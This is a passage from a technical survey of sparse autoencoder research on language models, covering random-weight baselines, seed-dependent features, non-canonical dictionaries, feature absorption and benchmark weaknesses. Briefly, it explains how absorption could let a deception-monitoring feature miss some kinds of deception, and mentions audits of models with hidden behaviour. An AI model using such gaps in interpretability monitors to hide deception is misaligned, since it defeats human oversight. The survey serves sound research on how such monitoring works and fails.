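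The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model read a description of each feature and passages with some tokens marked, then judged whether the feature fired on the marked tokens. In many settings, features from trained models and models with random weights scored about the same. The gap was larger in small models such as Pythia-70M. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

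A random network can yield interpretable features because it passes on structure that is already in its input. Suppose an input vector x is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

Wx = (WD)z

This is a sparse sum with the same strengths z and new directions WD, so an autoencoder may still recover z. In toy experiments, random layers with ReLUs also seemed to make their input sparser. The Bristol team did not determine whether the sparsity already in the input or the sparsity added by the layers matters more in transformers.

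The features of trained and random models did differ in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens, which the team measured using entropy. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread equally over four tokens has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in random models.

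Anthropic's human ratings and its test of output effects distinguished its trained model from its random one, but its automated activation scores favoured the random model. Heap and colleagues write that Anthropic's automated scores had distinguished the two, which doesn't match the activation result. Still, both teams' results suggest that a high automated score is poor evidence that a model has learned anything. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and they cite a study of chess-playing models in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in the trained models.

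The best evidence that a feature is real is that changing it affects the model's output as its description predicts, because the autoencoder learns only from activations. Both groups showed this in 2023 for selected features.

### Different starting points, different features

An autoencoder also starts from random weights. If a model has one definite set of features, these weights shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this at EleutherAI in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, and changed only the random seed for the starting weights.

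Paulo and Belrose compared the two dictionaries by pairing each feature in one with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairs that made the average similarity as high as possible. This is stricter than matching each feature to its nearest neighbour. Suppose features A and B in one dictionary have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to feature C in the other, and 0.2 and 0.3 to feature D. Nearest-neighbour matching would give both A and B a good match in C, while one-to-one matching would pair A with C and B with D, a similarity of only 0.3. In practice, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

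They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a dictionary with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they compared nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

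These figures are compatible with Anthropic's median of 0.72, because Anthropic compared activations instead of weights, let several features share a match, and used a much smaller dictionary. In Paulo and Belrose's tests, the shared fraction fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. The fraction was also higher for autoencoders with the L1 penalty of 2023 than for TopK autoencoders, even at the same sparsity. Earlier researchers, using the L1 penalty and smaller dictionaries, had found that more than 90% of features were shared in GPT-2. Dan Braun, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues introduced output-preserving training in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), which also reports that its runs were robust to a change of seed.

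Many of the unshared features were interpretable, though shared features were easier to interpret on average. One unshared feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary was unrelated, with a similarity of only 0.10. Riggs Smith had noticed in 2023 that a second dictionary could miss meaningful features, and this work shows how common that is. It is also evidence against Conjecture's assumption that there is only one correct dictionary. If an autoencoder can split the same activations into interpretable parts in many ways, a feature isn't wrong just because another dictionary lacks it, though agreement is still encouraging.

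The unshared features may be less important to how the model works. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new training run. The features that reappeared reliably carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and the model's predictions. The others had little effect individually and mostly fired on rare words or spellings.

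Gerasimov and colleagues also suggest why such features vary. A model may use a small subspace of its activations, in which no direction is special. Take three dimensions within a larger space. One autoencoder might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might learn

(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔)

No direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so Paulo and Belrose's test would count all six as unshared. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional subspace. On artificial data with this kind of structure, Gerasimov and colleagues found that different runs recovered the same subspace but not the same features. In such cases, the subspace is real, but the individual features depend partly on the autoencoder.

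More data may not solve the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that autoencoders can behave alike without learning the same features.

### Is there one right dictionary?

Researchers also have to choose a dictionary's size, and Anthropic had already seen features split as dictionaries grew. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would reveal an ideal set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, including Lee Sharkey and Neel Nanda, tested whether autoencoders approach such a set. They call a set "canonical" if it is unique and complete and its features cannot be divided further.

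To test completeness, the team added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the activation is 2d and the smaller dictionary already reconstructs it perfectly, adding a second copy of the feature for d gives 4d and raises the squared error from 0 to 4. If the smaller dictionary has no feature for d, adding one lowers the error. A feature that lowers the error therefore carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks.

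The team trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and also used two of Google DeepMind's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Features with no close match in the smaller dictionary usually lowered the error. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, as Templeton and colleagues had also concluded from the London boroughs for which they found no feature.

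To test whether features divide further, the team trained an autoencoder on the decoder directions of another autoencoder instead of on a model's activations. This "meta-SAE" represented 49,152 features with a dictionary of 2,304 entries, using about four entries for each feature. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

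The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. The decomposition also doesn't show that the model lacks a separate representation of Einstein. A model could represent him as a single concept whose direction points partly towards those for scientists and Germany because it affects the next word in some of the same ways they do. The result is stronger evidence against large dictionaries being lists of basic parts than against any one feature being real. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task.

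### Feature absorption

A feature that looks real can also have gaps that its description doesn't reveal. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, because anyone can check the right answer. In one of Google DeepMind's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, they found a feature that fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". A feature for the various spellings of "short" fired there instead.

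The model still knew that "short" starts with S, and the researchers traced where this information had gone:

1. They trained a linear probe to recognise words starting with S, which gave them a direction for that concept.
2. The "short" feature pointed slightly along this direction, about a fifth as much as the main S feature did. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount.
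3. When they removed the "short" feature, the model became much worse at naming the first letter.
4. When they first took the S direction out of the "short" feature and then removed what remained, the effect disappeared.

The sparsity penalty causes absorption whenever one concept implies another. The team showed this with artificial data in which a broad concept appeared in 25% of examples and a narrow one in 5%, always together with the broad one. Both had strength 1, and their directions were at right angles. If an autoencoder gives each concept its own feature, the average L1 penalty is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, before multiplying by λ. It can instead use one feature for both concepts together, with a strength of 1.41, and another that fires only when the broad concept appears alone. The penalty is then 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41, or about 0.27, and the reconstruction is still perfect. When the two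 concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder learned both correctly.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones for Gemma 2 2B and their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. No autoencoder feature matched the linear probe at identifying first letters. Changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary helped only partly.

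Absorption is a serious problem for monitoring. A feature that fires on most examples of deception could miss a particular kind, and reading the examples on which it fires wouldn't reveal the gap. Absorption does less to undermine the claim that the model represents the concept, since the linear probe finds the concept and the model uses it, even though the autoencoder has divided the cases in a misleading way.

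### Are the features useful?

If nobody can say which features are the right ones, researchers can at least ask whether features help with a task. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined eight measures and applied them to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Besides reconstruction and automated scores, the measures include:

- **Sparse probing:** how well the single best feature recognises a concept such as positive sentiment.
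- **Separating attributes:** whether editing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still knows that Parisians speak French.
- **Removing a false cue:** whether switching off about 20 features can stop a classifier for people's professions from relying on gender.
- **Unlearning:** whether suppressing features makes the model worse at questions about dangerous biology without harming its other knowledge.

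Better reconstruction didn't reliably lead to better results on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other designs but did best on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods that don't use autoencoders beat every autoencoder design on several tasks.

Two other results from early 2025 were stronger evidence for the same point. AxBench, a benchmark by researchers at Stanford, compared ways of steering Gemma 2 2B and 9B and of detecting concepts in their activations. Prompting worked best for steering, and simple methods such as taking the difference between average activations with and without a concept worked best for detection. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes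 on raw activations detected harmful intent in users' requests better than probes on autoencoder features, including on kinds of requests that the probes had not seen in training.

These comparisons test known concepts, for which researchers have labelled examples. Kenny Peng and colleagues replied in 2025 that autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. A linear probe can find only the concepts researchers chose to look for, whereas autoencoders had already revealed unexpected features, such as those for base64 and sarcasm.

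The reply is plausible but harder to test, because a benchmark needs an answer that its designers already know. Auditing experiments come closest to a test, since the auditor doesn't know the hidden behaviour. Features sometimes revealed what auditors had missed in conversation with the model, but on average they helped only a little. A discovered feature also only suggests a concept to investigate. Once researchers have named the concept, they can collect examples and build a probe, which will probably detect it more reliably than the feature does.

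Some benchmarks are weak tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes an experiment with a deliberately broken autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. The encoder was intact, but the decoder's directions were shuffled among the features, so each feature fired on the right text and then added the wrong direction. The autoencoder still scored normally on three of six evaluations, including sparse probing and automated scoring, because those three use only the encoder. The other three, which change features and measure the effect, revealed the fault. An autoencoder with random directions scored lower on all six, but it still scored about 0.74 on two probing tests, which a careless reader could mistake for modest success.

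*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) made a similar comparison by training autoencoders with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at its random starting values. With five features per concept, these came within 3–8% of fully trained autoencoders on sparse probing. Another version, whose decoder could move only slightly from its random start, preserved the language model's predictions about as well as a fully trained one. A large dictionary with few active features can evidently score well on such measures without learning meaningful directions. This weakens claims about whole dictionaries that rest on average scores, but it doesn't cast doubt on features that researchers have tested individually by removing them or steering with them.

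### Who found the limits?

Anthropic was the first of these groups to report that automated scores could favour a random model, in an appendix to its 2023 paper. Outsiders established most of the other limits using open models. Researchers at LASR Labs, University College London and Decode Research, along with an independent researcher, identified absorption. Leask and colleagues came from Durham University, Decode Research and Apollo Research, among other places. SAEBench involved several independent researchers and one co-author at Anthropic. Google DeepMind, which reported negative results, is a developer, but it had published the weights of its Gemma models and hundreds of dictionaries for them.

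The tests described here used models with at most about 9 billion parameters, and Leask and colleagues note that they didn't study dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less across seeds. If that trend continues, a second dictionary for Sonnet with 34 million features, which only Anthropic could train, would differ from the first even more than Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries differed from each other.
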